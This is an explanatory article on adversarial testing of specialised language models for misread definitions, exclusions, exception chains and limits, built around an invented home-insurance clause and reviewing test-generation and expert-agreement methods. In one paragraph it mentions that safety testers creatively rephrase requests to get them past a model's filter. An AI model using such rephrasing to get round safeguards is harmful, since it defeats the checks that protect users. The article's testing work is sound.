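# Adversarial testing of specialised language models for misread terms, exclusions and unusual cases

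## What does it mean for a specialised language model to misread a document?

Adversarial testing of a specialised language model is the practice of giving the model inputs that testers expect it to get wrong, to learn where and how it fails. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including answers to questions. People now use these programs to answer questions about insurance policies, contracts, statutes and medical records. In such documents, one narrowly defined word or one exception in a later sentence can reverse the right answer, and a model that handles everyday questions well may still get that case wrong. The errors at issue arise because the document is hard to read correctly, not because someone has tried to trick the model.

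A domain-specific language model is used for one specialised field. Developers have two main ways of making one, and the first is to train a general model further on text from the field. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) did this for medicine in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, training three well-known general models on German medical text. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did it for insurance in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*. They trained their INS-S1 models, built at the Chinese company Ant Group, on textbooks, regulations and worked problems in underwriting and claims.

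Alternatively, developers leave the general model unchanged and supply the field's documents and instructions with each question. Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026), in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, built such a system for the policies that determine which treatments a health insurer pays for. A search component finds the passages relevant to a case, and the system sorts them into explicit facts and rules for a human reviewer. In practice, training a model and supplying it with documents overlap. Song, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, identify four ways to add specialist knowledge, including small add-on modules and better-written instructions. Zhu and colleagues also trained INS-S1 to answer from retrieved documents.

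Both kinds of system can misread a document by relying on patterns they learned in training. A model trained on thousands of policies learns what a word usually means in a policy. A general model given the actual policy still relies on what it learned from other text. These patterns usually help, but they cause errors when the document departs from them.

A misreading is a wrong answer that arises because the model gave a word, rule or fact a meaning or scope that the governing document does not give it. The governing document is whatever text decides the matter, such as a policy, a statute, a clinical guideline or a set of written instructions. Wrong answers can also have other causes: the search component may never find the relevant clause, or the model may fabricate content. Patterson, South and colleagues (2026), in *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, compare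 language models with the people who extract facts from patients' charts, and observe that both can misread or infer more than the evidence supports. They class hallucination, meaning fluent content with no basis in the source text, separately. A reviewer can catch an invented clause by looking for it in the policy, but that check will not reveal that the model has applied a real, accurately quoted clause too widely.

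### An invented clause

The following clause comes from no real policy, but its parts all have counterparts in real ones:

> We cover damage to the dwelling. We do not cover water damage, unless the water escaped from a burst pipe. This exception does not apply if the dwelling had been unoccupied for more than 30 days. "Dwelling" means the main building and any attached garage.

The last sentence is a local definition, meaning one that a particular document gives to a term and that may differ from ordinary usage. Here "dwelling" includes an attached garage, which few people would call a dwelling, so the clause covers a fire in an attached garage but not one in a garage across the yard. The definition also applies to the sentence about 30 days. If a lodger lives in a converted garage attached to an otherwise empty house, the dwelling is arguably occupied, and a reader who has forgotten the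 definition would miss this.

Local definitions differ between documents, even within one line of business. In the Insurance Services Office's *Homeowners 3* (2010), a standard American policy form, a sideline that is not a trade or occupation generally counts as a "business" if it brought in more than $2,000 in the year before the policy starts. In a policy from the American insurer Safeco (2018), the figure is $3,000. A sideline of this kind that earned $2,500 would therefore count as a business under the first policy but not the second. A reader can't work this out from general knowledge of insurance and has to check the definition, which in a long policy may be many pages from the clause that depends on it.

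The second sentence of the invented clause begins with an exclusion, which removes something from what a rule or policy would otherwise cover. NAIC's *Understanding Your Homeowners or Renter's Policy* (2012), a consumer guide from the association of American state insurance regulators, lists flood and earthquake as typical exclusions. The invented clause excludes water damage. It then makes an exception for a burst pipe, and the 30-day sentence makes an exception to that exception. This is an exception chain, a rule limited by an exception that is itself limited by a further exception, and each link reverses the answer. Damage to the dwelling is covered, but not if it came from water. Water damage from a burst pipe is covered, but not if the house had stood unoccupied for 31 days.

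The scope of the last link is easy to get wrong. Suppose a vandal wrecks the kitchen after the house has stood empty for 90 days. The 30-day sentence withdraws only the burst-pipe exception, and cover for vandalism doesn't depend on that exception, so the insurer must pay. However, most British home policies withdraw cover for malicious damage, theft and leaks once a home has been unoccupied for a set period, usually 30 or 60 days, according to *Unoccupied properties*, guidance from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British financial firms and their customers. A model that has learned this pattern well could wrongly refuse the vandalism claim by applying the usual rule instead of this policy's wording.

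Real chains are often harder to follow than the invented one. The Insurance Services Office form excludes damage from frozen plumbing, unless the owner took reasonable care either to keep the building heated or to shut off the water and drain the system. But if the building has an automatic sprinkler system, the owner must keep both the water and the heating on, so draining the pipes, which preserves cover in a house without sprinklers, can forfeit it. The same form excludes mould but covers hidden mould caused by a plumbing leak. A local definition then limits that exception by leaving sump pumps out of "plumbing system".

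"More than 30 days" is a numerical limit, so an absence of exactly 30 days leaves the burst-pipe exception in place, but an absence of 31 days removes it. A reader can also go wrong by applying a limit from one clause to another. In the Safeco policy, the vandalism exclusion begins only after a dwelling has been vacant for more than 60 consecutive days, but the frozen-pipe exclusion applies while the dwelling is "vacant, unoccupied or under construction", with no minimum number of days.

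The invented clause does not define the remaining term, "unoccupied", so it is unclear whether a house is unoccupied when the owner is abroad for six weeks and a neighbour comes in every week to check it. Drafters often leave this word undefined. For example, Safeco's list of nineteen specially defined terms includes "salvage" and "volunteer" but not "unoccupied". Where a British insurer has not defined the word, the Financial Ombudsman Service starts from its ordinary meaning and the purpose of the contract, and usually adopts the meaning most favourable to the customer. In some cases it has treated a home as occupied because someone visited reasonably often, even though nobody slept there every night.

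A definition can reverse that result. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4557657* is a decision about a leak in a holiday let that had been without a tenant for 37 days. The owners' agent had inspected it three times in that period. But the policy had its own definition of "Vacant or Disused", which took in any building untenanted, or not actively used as a tenanted property, for more than 30 consecutive days, and the ombudsman concluded that inspections did not amount to occupation or active use. So regular visits can make a home occupied under a policy that leaves the word open and make no difference under a policy that defines its terms. (The owners won anyway. The ombudsman thought it unfair to rely on the exclusion when a joint had failed suddenly, days after an inspection. What a document means and what a fair outcome would be are separate questions, and a model can get either one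 wrong.)

### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

The word "unoccupied" is open to interpretation in more than one way. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, and the reader has to choose among them. A vague term has one meaning with an unclear boundary, so the reader has to decide whether a particular case falls inside it. Their example of a vague term is "tall", because everyone knows which property it refers to, but no particular height makes a person tall.

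"Unoccupied" is both ambiguous and vague. The Financial Ombudsman Service points out that it could mean that a property is uninhabitable or that nobody was living there. Only one of these meanings applies when a family camps in a house with no working kitchen, or when a comfortable house stands empty. Choosing "nobody was living there" removes the ambiguity but leaves the vagueness, because an owner who sleeps at home one night a week, or one night a month, is still a borderline case. Defining the term does not always help, since some insurers require the owner to stay overnight "regularly" without specifying how often.

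Missing information is a gap in the facts, and the policy's wording may still be clear. *Escape of water claims in unoccupied properties* (Clements, 2023), written for the same ombudsman service, gives the case of a leak discovered on day 31 under a policy with a 30-day limit. If the evidence suggests that the leak started on day 29, the service is unlikely to support an insurer that applies the exclusion. Without that evidence, and with only the date of discovery on the claim form, a careful reader still can't tell when the pipe burst, so somebody has to ask.

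Ambiguous terms, vague terms and missing facts call for different answers. For an ambiguous term, a good answer sets out the possible meanings or gives a reason for choosing one. For a vague term, it explains why the case is close. For a missing fact, it names the fact and explains how the result depends on it. A model that answers "not covered" in all three cases, without qualification, treats an open question as settled. This is a misreading even if a court would later agree with the result, because the answer presents the document as more precise than it is.

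Many terms look ambiguous in isolation but are clear in context. Gur-Arieh and colleagues exclude such terms, but they are important for testing because a model's reading of them can be plainly wrong. Patterson and colleagues note that "PE" in clinical notes can stand for pulmonary embolism, pulmonary edema or physical examination, among other things, and the surrounding text usually shows which is meant. A model can also misread a document in which every word is unambiguous. If a note says that the patient's mother had a fever during pregnancy, a model that reports a feverish patient has understood the word "fever" but attributed the fever to the wrong person.

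### Typical cases and hard cases

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, the answers against which a test marks the model right or wrong. Its builders generally want the questions to resemble those that the model will meet in use. An adversarial test suite is a set of inputs chosen because they are likely to make the system fail, not because they are typical. Potts, in *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, describes the procedure: the tester looks at the system and the data behind it, and writes new examples that he or she suspects or knows will be challenging. Potts adds that there is no need to be very adversarial about it. A test may simply check whether a system copes with negation or with numerical terms, which is close to what an exclusion and a 30-day limit demand. (How testers turn a clause into a set of cases is the subject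 of the next section.)

Potts also raises the possibility that a failure lies in the data and not in the model. For example, if the tester leaves the definition of "dwelling" out of the text given to the model, a wrong answer about the garage is not evidence of how the model reads definitions.

The word "adversarial" is also used for safety testing. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, contains the same contrast between test sets that mirror real use and test sets picked to provoke failure, but it mainly covers violations of safety policy, such as hateful or dangerous output. Safety testers may phrase a request creatively to get it past a filter. A test for misreading has no filter to get past, and the homeowner with the burst pipe is asking plainly and in good faith whether the insurer will pay. A model that refuses every harmful request could still misapply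 the 30-day limit.

The average score on an ordinary benchmark can hide a misreading, because on most claims the wrong reading and the right reading give the same answer. A model that ignored the 30-day sentence would still be right about every fire, every flood and every burst pipe in an occupied house. It would go wrong only on an edge case, meaning a case that is rare, or lies at the limit of a rule, so that the usual pattern gives the wrong answer. If one claim in 500 involves a pipe that burst in a long-empty house, and the model makes no other mistakes, its expected accuracy is 99.8% on typical claims but zero on the claims that depend on the 30-day sentence. Those errors all affect people who leave their houses empty for long periods. An owner who asks before a long trip whether burst pipes are covered, and is told that they are, has less reason to drain the system.

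*The Flaw of Averages* (2025), by Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, makes the general point that a total score can make a model look broadly competent when its strengths and weaknesses are concentrated in particular areas. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "hidden stratification" for a model that scores well overall but consistently fails on a small, important subset, and gives the example of a medical imaging system that misses a rare but aggressive cancer. One remedy is to report accuracy separately for each subset, but this only works if the test includes the subset. If burst pipes in long-empty houses make up one claim in 500, a random sample of 300 claims has about a 55% chance of containing none. If the sample contains one, a wrong answer lowers the score by a third of a percentage point. Somebody therefore has to write cases on purpose to test how a model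 handles the 30-day sentence.

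## How are test cases derived from a policy, statute or guideline?

Testers can derive a case such as the burst pipe in a long-empty house from the policy. They extract each rule, split it into conditions that are either true or false, list the combinations of those conditions, and write a claim for each combination worth testing. They also get the reference answer from the rules, because the conditions a claim meets determine whether the policy covers it. The same procedure works for a statute or a clinical guideline. Each step can introduce mistakes, though, and a faulty test can mark a correct reading wrong.

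### Extracting the rules

Finding every rule in a long document is easier one section at a time. *CornerCase* (Singha, Qian and colleagues, 2026) derived tests for internet software from the technical documents that specify how the software must behave. A language model read each document section by section and copied every sentence that restricts an input, word for word and with its section number. The tool then added the text of any other section the sentence referred to. In an insurance policy, this added text would often be a local definition. Copying the original wording postpones interpretation, and the section number lets a tester trace each test back to its source.

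The invented clause contains four rules and a definition, and each rule depends on one yes/no fact:

- whether the damage is to the dwelling, as the policy defines it
- whether it is water damage
- whether the water escaped from a burst pipe
- whether the dwelling had been unoccupied for more than 30 days

The policy pays for damage to the dwelling that was not caused by water. It also pays for water damage to the dwelling if the water came from a burst pipe and the dwelling had not been unoccupied for more than 30 days.

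Some rules require a minimum number of conditions rather than a chain of them. *CPGPrompt* (2026), a system that turns clinical guidelines into decision trees, gives the example of a migraine diagnosis that requires at least two of three listed features. Three features give eight combinations, of which four meet the rule. The most informative test cases are patients with exactly one or two features, because changing a single feature can change whether they meet the rule.

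Models now do much of the extraction, and their errors carry into every later step. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compared rules that models had extracted from legal text with 95 official rule sets behind a Dutch government portal. The outcomes agreed only 51–53% of the time on average, and results tended to be worse for text with longer sentences and more cross-references. *CPGPrompt* extracted time-based criteria, such as symptoms lasting more than a set number of weeks, less precisely than clinical conditions. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), a tool for rules about who may use which computer resources, has trouble generating tests for nested, compound and time-based conditions. The 30-day sentence is both nested and time-based, so automatic methods are probably weakest on rules like it, which are also the rules that most need testing.

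A second model can check the rules the first one extracts, but how much this helps is unclear. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that its reviewing model "catches roughly 5–10% of cases" in which the first model invented or missed a requirement. This could mean that 5–10% of the extracted rules needed repair, or that the reviewer missed at least nine errors in ten.

Checking can also distort a test suite by discarding difficult rules. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a model turned 3,796 guideline recommendations into decision trees, and only 2,800 passed a check for completeness, clear conditions and support in the guideline. The quarter that failed is unlikely to be random, because vague conditions are harder to turn into trees. A suite built from the rest would probably contain too few vague terms.

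If the extraction drops the 30-day sentence from the invented clause, the reference answer for a burst pipe in a long-empty house becomes "covered". The test then fails a model that reads the policy correctly and passes one that overlooks the same sentence.

### Listing the combinations

Four yes/no facts give 16 combinations. Four of these are impossible because they have water escaping from a burst pipe but no water damage. The policy covers three of the remaining 12. If fire stands for every kind of damage other than water, the covered claims are a fire in a dwelling that had been unoccupied for more than 30 days, a fire in a dwelling that had not, and a burst pipe in a dwelling that had not.

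A model could score well on these 12 cases without reading carefully. A model that always answers "not covered" gets nine right. One that ignores the 30-day sentence gets 11, failing only on the burst pipe in the long-empty house. One that applies the 30-day sentence to every kind of damage also gets 11, wrongly rejecting only the claim for the fire in the long-empty house.

Minimal pairs separate these readings better. A minimal pair is two test cases that differ in one fact and have different correct answers, and the 12 cases contain seven of them. Three pairs change whether the damage is to the dwelling, two change whether water caused it, one changes whether the water came from a burst pipe, and one changes whether the dwelling had been unoccupied for more than 30 days. If a model earns credit only when it answers both halves of a pair correctly, a model that refuses every claim scores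 zero out of seven. A model that ignores only the 30-day sentence scores six, and the pair it fails shows which sentence it ignored.

A model that applies the 30-day sentence too widely scores five out of seven, but the pairs it fails are less helpful because neither changes the length of the absence. Comparing a fire in an occupied house with one in a long-empty house diagnoses the error better. The policy covers both fires, so they don't form a minimal pair, but a model that approves one claim and refuses the other must be relying on a fact that should not matter.

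Testers can't list every combination for a long policy. Twenty yes/no facts give more than a million. A cheaper approach is to find at least one minimal pair for each fact, and for the invented clause five claims are enough:

1. A pipe bursts in an occupied house, and the policy covers the damage.
2. A pipe bursts in a detached garage instead.
3. Rain, and not a burst pipe, floods the occupied house.
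4. A pipe bursts after the house has been unoccupied for more than 30 days.
5. A fire damages the occupied house, which differs from the rain claim only in that water did not cause the damage.

These five claims include a pair for every fact, but a model that wrongly applies the 30-day sentence to fires would still pass all of them. To catch this error, the tester needs a sixth claim, for a fire in a house that has been empty for more than 30 days.

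A test set that covers every combination of the chosen facts can also have the same correct answer for almost every case. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests models on the British requirement to pass an exam about life in the UK. It combines three yes/no facts (whether the applicant passed, had a medical exemption or benefited from official discretion) with seven ages, giving 56 scenarios. The ages include 17, 18, 64 and 65, because the rule exempts people under 18 and people aged 65 or over. Under the benchmark's own formula, only three of the 56 applicants are ineligible: those aged 18, 30 and 64 who did not pass and have neither a medical exemption nor discretion in their favour. A model that always answered "eligible" would score about 95%.

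### Adding limits, definitions and unclear facts

The combinations treat "more than 30 days" as either true or false, so they can't show whether a model puts the limit in the right place. A boundary test checks this with a case just inside, at or just outside a limit stated in a rule. Singha and colleagues write all three for each limit. For a burst pipe in the dwelling, these would be claims after 29, 30 and 31 days without an occupant. The 30-day claim catches a model that reads "more than 30 days" as "30 days or more".

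How the tester states the period also matters. If a claim form gives the date the owner left and the date the pipe burst, the model has to do calendar arithmetic and perhaps decide whether the day of departure counts. Both are worth testing, but a wrong answer would no longer show that the model had misread "more than".

Two other additions test the policy's terms. A fire in a detached garage tests the definition of "dwelling", especially when paired with an identical fire in an attached garage. A burst pipe during the owner's six-week absence, with a neighbour visiting every week, tests how the model handles "unoccupied", which the policy doesn't define. The tester can't derive a "covered" or "not covered" answer for this case, and so has to explain in the reference answer why the question is open. The next section covers how experts settle on such an answer.

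The table gives an example of each main input type, using the invented clause throughout.

| Input type | Example claim | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Local definition | Fire damages an attached garage. | Covered |
| Exclusion | Rain comes through the roof and soaks a bedroom. | Not covered |
| Exception chain | A pipe bursts after the house has been unoccupied for 90 days. | Not covered |
| Exception with a narrow scope | Fire damages the kitchen after the house has been unoccupied for 90 days. | Covered |
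| Numerical limit | A pipe bursts after the house has been unoccupied for exactly 30 days. | Covered |
| Ambiguous term | A pipe bursts in a house where a family has camped for six weeks without a working kitchen. | Depends on whether "unoccupied" means "uninhabitable" or "with nobody living there" |
| Vague term | A pipe bursts during the owner's six-week absence, and a neighbour visits weekly. | Open, because the policy sets no minimum level of use |
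| Missing fact | On day 31 of an absence, the owner's agent finds damage from a burst pipe. | Depends on when the pipe burst |
| Irrelevant detail | A pipe bursts in an occupied house. The house next door has been empty for a year. | Covered |
| Changed wording | "We got back from a weekend away and the pipe under the sink had split and soaked the kitchen." | Covered |

### Turning conditions into realistic claims

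Customers don't write lists of true and false conditions, so the tester puts each case into ordinary language, preferably after settling the correct answer. *HOLogicBench* (2026), whose legal questions draw partly on Chinese criminal law, first states the rules and a plan for each case in formal logic, uses a solver to verify the answer, and only then puts the material into words. The formal version keeps separate the facts of the case, the concepts they establish, the articles that apply and the rules for resolving conflicts. When a model gets a case wrong, the tester can look for the step where its reasoning departed from the plan.

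*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model to write the cases. The model receives a path through a clinical guideline, with each condition marked "yes" or "no", and turns it into a patient history in the style of a medical textbook. The history must state every "yes" positively and every "no" negatively, without mentioning the guideline's steps. This preserves the reference answer, but it may make the cases too easy, because a history that addresses every condition gives the model being tested a list of the relevant facts. Real notes often leave out what the patient does not have, and few homeowners reporting water damage say that it did not come from a burst pipe.

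Testers also write several versions of the same claim, changing the names, the order of events or the level of formality. The model's answer should stay the same. This is an example of a metamorphic relation, a rule for how a known change in the input should affect the output, if at all. Somebody has to check that the new wording preserves the facts, because a phrase like "the house was empty" could mean that it had no people in it or no furniture.

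A test case meant to fall outside a rule can accidentally fall inside it. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes this problem in tests of computer permissions. A model writing a case in which the system should refuse access may give the file's owner and the person requesting access the same identity, which makes the request legitimate. The paper's tool looks for such cases and changes one condition to restore the intended answer. An insurance tester writing a case about an unoccupied house could make a similar mistake by adding a lodger in the attached garage as background detail, because the lodger would arguably make the house occupied.

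Experts review the finished cases to catch errors like these, and their time is often the scarcest resource. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that each review session produce several test cases and reference answers for the organisation to keep. One discussion of the word "unoccupied" might produce cases about a weekly visitor, a monthly visitor and an owner who sleeps at home on Sundays. Automating test generation increases the pressure on reviewers. Singha and colleagues generated tests so quickly that validating and understanding the results became the bottleneck.

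A test case that a model fails repeatedly is worth checking again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, warns that when a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is usually broken. If the case tests a difficult clause, the model may also be misreading it the same way each time, so the reviewer has to work through the clause to find out which explanation is right.

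### Checklists, contrast sets and AdaTest

Researchers adapted most of these techniques from software testing to language before today's chatbots existed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for planning tests as a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, and the columns are three types of test. The first type uses simple examples with known answers, the second makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another, and the third makes a change that should shift the output in a known direction.

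Templates with interchangeable words produced large numbers of examples. In tests of whether software could tell positive comments from negative ones, one commercial product failed 76.4% of simple negated sentences like "I didn't love the food". In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many faults. An insurance tester can use CheckList's grid with exclusions, definitions and time limits as the rows.

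Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to existing test questions, usually changing the right answer. Each resulting group of near-identical questions is a contrast set, and a model is consistent on it only if it answers every question correctly. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited questions than on the originals, by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, writing roughly 1,000 questions took about one person-week. Gardner and colleagues also point out that such tests can reveal a wrong reading, but passing them doesn't prove that a model has read the rule correctly, since nobody can write every case near a boundary. A model that applies a 30-day limit correctly at 30 and 31 days may still go wrong when the same limit appears in a different clause.

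They also chose not to let a model's mistakes guide the experts as they wrote, because the cases would then reflect that model's quirks. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) takes the opposite approach with a tool called AdaTest. A language model proposes many variations on a few starting tests, and AdaTest runs them on the system under test and ranks the most likely failures first. A person keeps the valid ones, which shape the next round of proposals. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

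The choice depends on the test's purpose. An insurer that wants to find faults in one system before launch benefits from searching where that system is weak. If it wants to compare several systems, a suite built from one system's failures would be unfair to that system. AdaTest may also be slower on policies and statutes, because a reviewer has to work through an exception chain to know whether a proposed test is valid, while most people can see at a glance whether "I really like this place" is positive.

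### Generating tests from written rules

In *Inverting the Shield*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that derives tests from a document automatically. It splits compound sentences into single rules, expresses each rule as a set of logical conditions, and looks for situations that would meet them. They built it to test whether models comply with safety policies, but its way of processing text would suit other written rules. Each test is linked to the clause it came from, so testers can calculate what share of the clauses has at least one test. If an insurer raised the 30-day limit to 60, its testers could also use the links to find every case that depends on the old figure. Testing a high share of clauses is only a minimum standard, however, because one case can't show that a model gets both sides of a limit right.

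The best evidence on how such tests compare with experts' own comes from finance. Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, generated tests for trading software from the rules of six stock exchanges. Their system, RAFT, builds a common vocabulary for the field from elements that at least two of three language models propose. It then rewrites each rule in "if … then" form and checks whether it can be tested. One rule failed because it referred to the "core bond trading session" without giving the hours. For rules that pass, RAFT produces cases that should succeed, cases that should fail and cases at the limits.

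Xue and colleagues compared the results with test cases that financial firms use. Each method's score combined how many of its tests were correct with how many of the firms' tests it found. RAFT scored 91.7%, close to the 93.9% average of three senior testing engineers, while models that wrote tests directly from the rules scored 21.9%. RAFT took about 2.5 hours including expert review, compared with 5.7 hours for the engineers. Singha and colleagues likewise found that extracting the constraints before writing tests exposed up to 22 times as many anomalies as asking for tests in a single step.

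A published example from RAFT shows how a definition can be distorted. A New York Stock Exchange rule defines a block of shares as at least 10,000 shares, or a quantity with a market value of at least $200,000. RAFT's version records the $200,000 under "Price", presumably the nearest entry in its vocabulary. Anyone who took that to mean the price of one share would test the wrong boundary. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their system may capture exceptional clauses, which matter most in a test of misreading, only partially or inaccurately. They still recommend expert review where mistakes would be serious.

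### Inferring limits from a system's replies

An outside tester may not have the rules that a system follows. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as changing a booking. It infers the rules only from the messages between agent and user.

AdaT² begins with 24 exploratory conversations in which a language model plays the customer. Agents often state their rules, especially when they refuse a request. An airline agent might explain, for example, that all flights in a reservation must be in the same cabin class. AdaT² extracts statements from these replies, each giving one condition and the behaviour expected when it holds. A model then writes a plain test for each statement.

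AdaT² also writes transformed tests by combining a statement with one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as leaving out a required detail or setting a number to zero. In one experiment, 126 statements gave 11,466 possible pairs, but a run could try only 400. It therefore prioritises statements unlike those it has already used and learns which instructions tend to produce usable tests.

Lin and colleagues ran AdaT² on simulated agents for an airline, a retailer, a bank and a telecoms company. Between 62.7% and 83.3% of its tests were valid boundary tests whose expected behaviour followed explicitly from the agent's documents. The range was 47.7% to 68.1% for AgentEval, an earlier tool that Lin, Zhang and colleagues described in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). AgentEval maps the steps of a conversation but does not record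 what the agent should do at each one, so the model writing the tests often relies on general expectations about good service.

These percentages depend on the language model that judged which tests were valid. It had access to the documents and agreed with a human expert on 85% of a sample of 60 tests. Two models from other companies agreed with the expert on only about two-thirds.

Lin and colleagues then planted faults by rewriting one passage of an agent's policy at a time. AdaT²'s tests detected all eight faults in the airline agent but only four of eight in the retail agent. AgentEval detected five of the airline faults and two of the retail faults. The four retail faults that every method missed concerned identifying a customer by a stated user ID, transferring a customer to a human, the accepted reasons for cancelling an order, and which items a customer could receive in exchange.

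A test counted as detecting a planted fault only if the original agent passed it and the altered agent failed. The experiment therefore measures how well AdaT² detects a change, and gives less information about misreadings that were present from the start. If an insurance agent told every customer that the 30-day sentence applied to vandalism, AdaT² could extract this as a rule and write tests that require it. The method assumes that the agent usually follows its policy.

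Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured a similar problem in ordinary software. They planted faults in code and asked a model to write tests from the faulty version. Between 8% and 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, and only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. AdaT² can still find existing faults, since a human expert confirmed 12 in the unaltered agents, and transformed tests found ten of these. But anyone who has the governing document should take the expected answers from it.

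AdaT² also produces few minimal pairs. Its tests covered both sides of only 7% to 21% of the explicit boundaries they reached, depending on the agent. A suite that covers only long-empty houses can't show whether the model distinguishes them from occupied ones.

### What each source of cases misses

Rule-derived tests are the most systematic. They can cover clauses that customers rarely invoke, and the derivation produces a reference answer along with each case. They don't cover anything the extraction missed, and the list of facts limits how realistic they can be. For example, the four facts in the invented clause cannot describe a house that catches fire and is then soaked by the firefighters' hoses. Rule-derived tests also don't measure how often each kind of claim occurs.

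An experienced claims handler would probably think of the hoses, and of the neighbour who visits every week. Cases written by experts include such complications, as well as law and professional practice that the document does not state. They take longer to produce, and their coverage depends on what the experts think of. *OpenExempt* (2026), which generates legal test cases from statutes written as computer code, notes that an earlier hand-crafted collection of tax problems contained only a few hundred examples. Gardner and colleagues don't expect even experts to find every gap by intuition. *InsClaimBench* (2026) combines the two approaches in insurance. Claims experts and models extract the rules together, and a model writes the claims.

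Logged failures are realistic test cases because a system got them wrong in real use. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from them. But a new system has no log, and an established system's log contains only the errors that somebody noticed. Anthropic observes that user reports are sparse and lean towards severe problems. In insurance, some misreadings would rarely be reported. A customer wrongly told that the policy excludes a fire in a long-empty house may never make a claim, and one wrongly told that burst pipes are always covered will find out only if a pipe bursts.

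A logged failure is more useful if the tester traces it to the clause that the model misread and writes similar cases. If the model wrongly refused a fire claim after a 90-day absence, the tester can write one case about a burst pipe after the same absence, another about a theft after the same absence, and a third about a fire in an occupied house. The answers would show whether the model applies the 30-day clause to every claim or has particular difficulty with fires.

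## How is the right answer decided when experts could disagree?

A test case is only useful if the tester can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Software engineers call whatever makes that decision a test oracle, and the oracle problem arises when the expected output is unknown, disputed or impractical to work out. For most claims under the invented clause, the right answer is clear from the wording, but two experienced claims handlers could disagree about the house with the weekly visitor. If the tester picks one answer as the reference, a model that gives the other is marked wrong for a reading that some professionals share.

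Testers can compute the answer from formal rules, ask several experts and measure how much they agree, or record the whole range of expert opinion. They can also do without a reference answer and compare the model's replies across related questions.

### Computing the answer from the rules

A program that applies a policy's conditions gives the same answer every time, but a mistake in the program can make that answer wrong. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks in which a system applies written rules to a case. One of them, RuleArena Tax, asks how much tax a person owes. The tax form says to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less, but the program that produced the reference answers left out the zero step. For one taxpayer, it carried forward −$1,090 and produced a refund of $387, when the correct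 answer under the form was $703 owed. Restoring the missing step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

A right final answer doesn't prove that the program that produced it is sound. In DeonticBench, a reference program had to total the exemptions for a taxpayer, Alice, and her dependent father, at $2,000 each. It counted the father twice and left Alice out, which still comes to $4,000. Adding a minimal pair, the same case without the father, would have exposed the fault, because the right total would be $2,000 and the program would return zero.

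Rerunning the program that produced the answers doesn't show whether they are right either. Xiao and Cai reran part of the code behind OpenExempt, the statute-based test described earlier, and reproduced the published figures, including some that contradict other answers in the same benchmark. One step limits the protection for an $8,200 car under a certain provision to $4,450, but the final answer protects the car's full value under that provision.

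Formal rules can't decide what a vague term means. A programmer who encodes "unoccupied" has to choose a test, such as whether anybody slept in the house. The program will give a definite answer about a house that a neighbour visits weekly, but that answer reflects the programmer's choice rather than the policy. Computed answers therefore suit exclusions, exception chains and numerical limits, but vague and ambiguous terms need human judgment.

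### Asking several experts

If experts working independently reach the same answer, the tester has some reason to trust it. The simple percentage of agreement is misleading, though, because experts will often agree by chance when they give one answer much more often than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

Suppose two claims handlers each read 100 burst-pipe claims. Both say "covered" for 70 of them and both say "not covered" for 10, so they agree on 80%. Each handler says "covered" 80 times in all. Two people who said "covered" 80% of the time without reading anything would both say it for 64% of claims (0.8 × 0.8) and would both say "not covered" for another 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone would therefore produce 68% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining 32% the handlers achieved:

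κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each handler had said "covered" for half the claims, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

Kappa can therefore look low when one answer is rare, even if the experts seldom disagree. For this reason, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, used Gwet's coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two handlers, Gwet's coefficient is about 0.71 and kappa is 0.375. On the verbal scale that Pakull and colleagues apply, the first is "substantial" agreement and the second only "fair", although both are calculated from the same answers. Readers therefore need to know which coefficient the tester used to interpret a claim of "substantial agreement".

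Low agreement among labellers is common in tests of language models. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item. Their average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

Written guidance can help graders agree. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) graded how serious it was for a clinical note to leave out a particular detail. Two language models grading without guidance agreed with a kappa of 0.177, and two models with a written scale reached 0.662. The pair of models and the set of details also differed, so the scale may not explain all of the improvement. Two clinicians later regraded separate samples using the scale. They matched the existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

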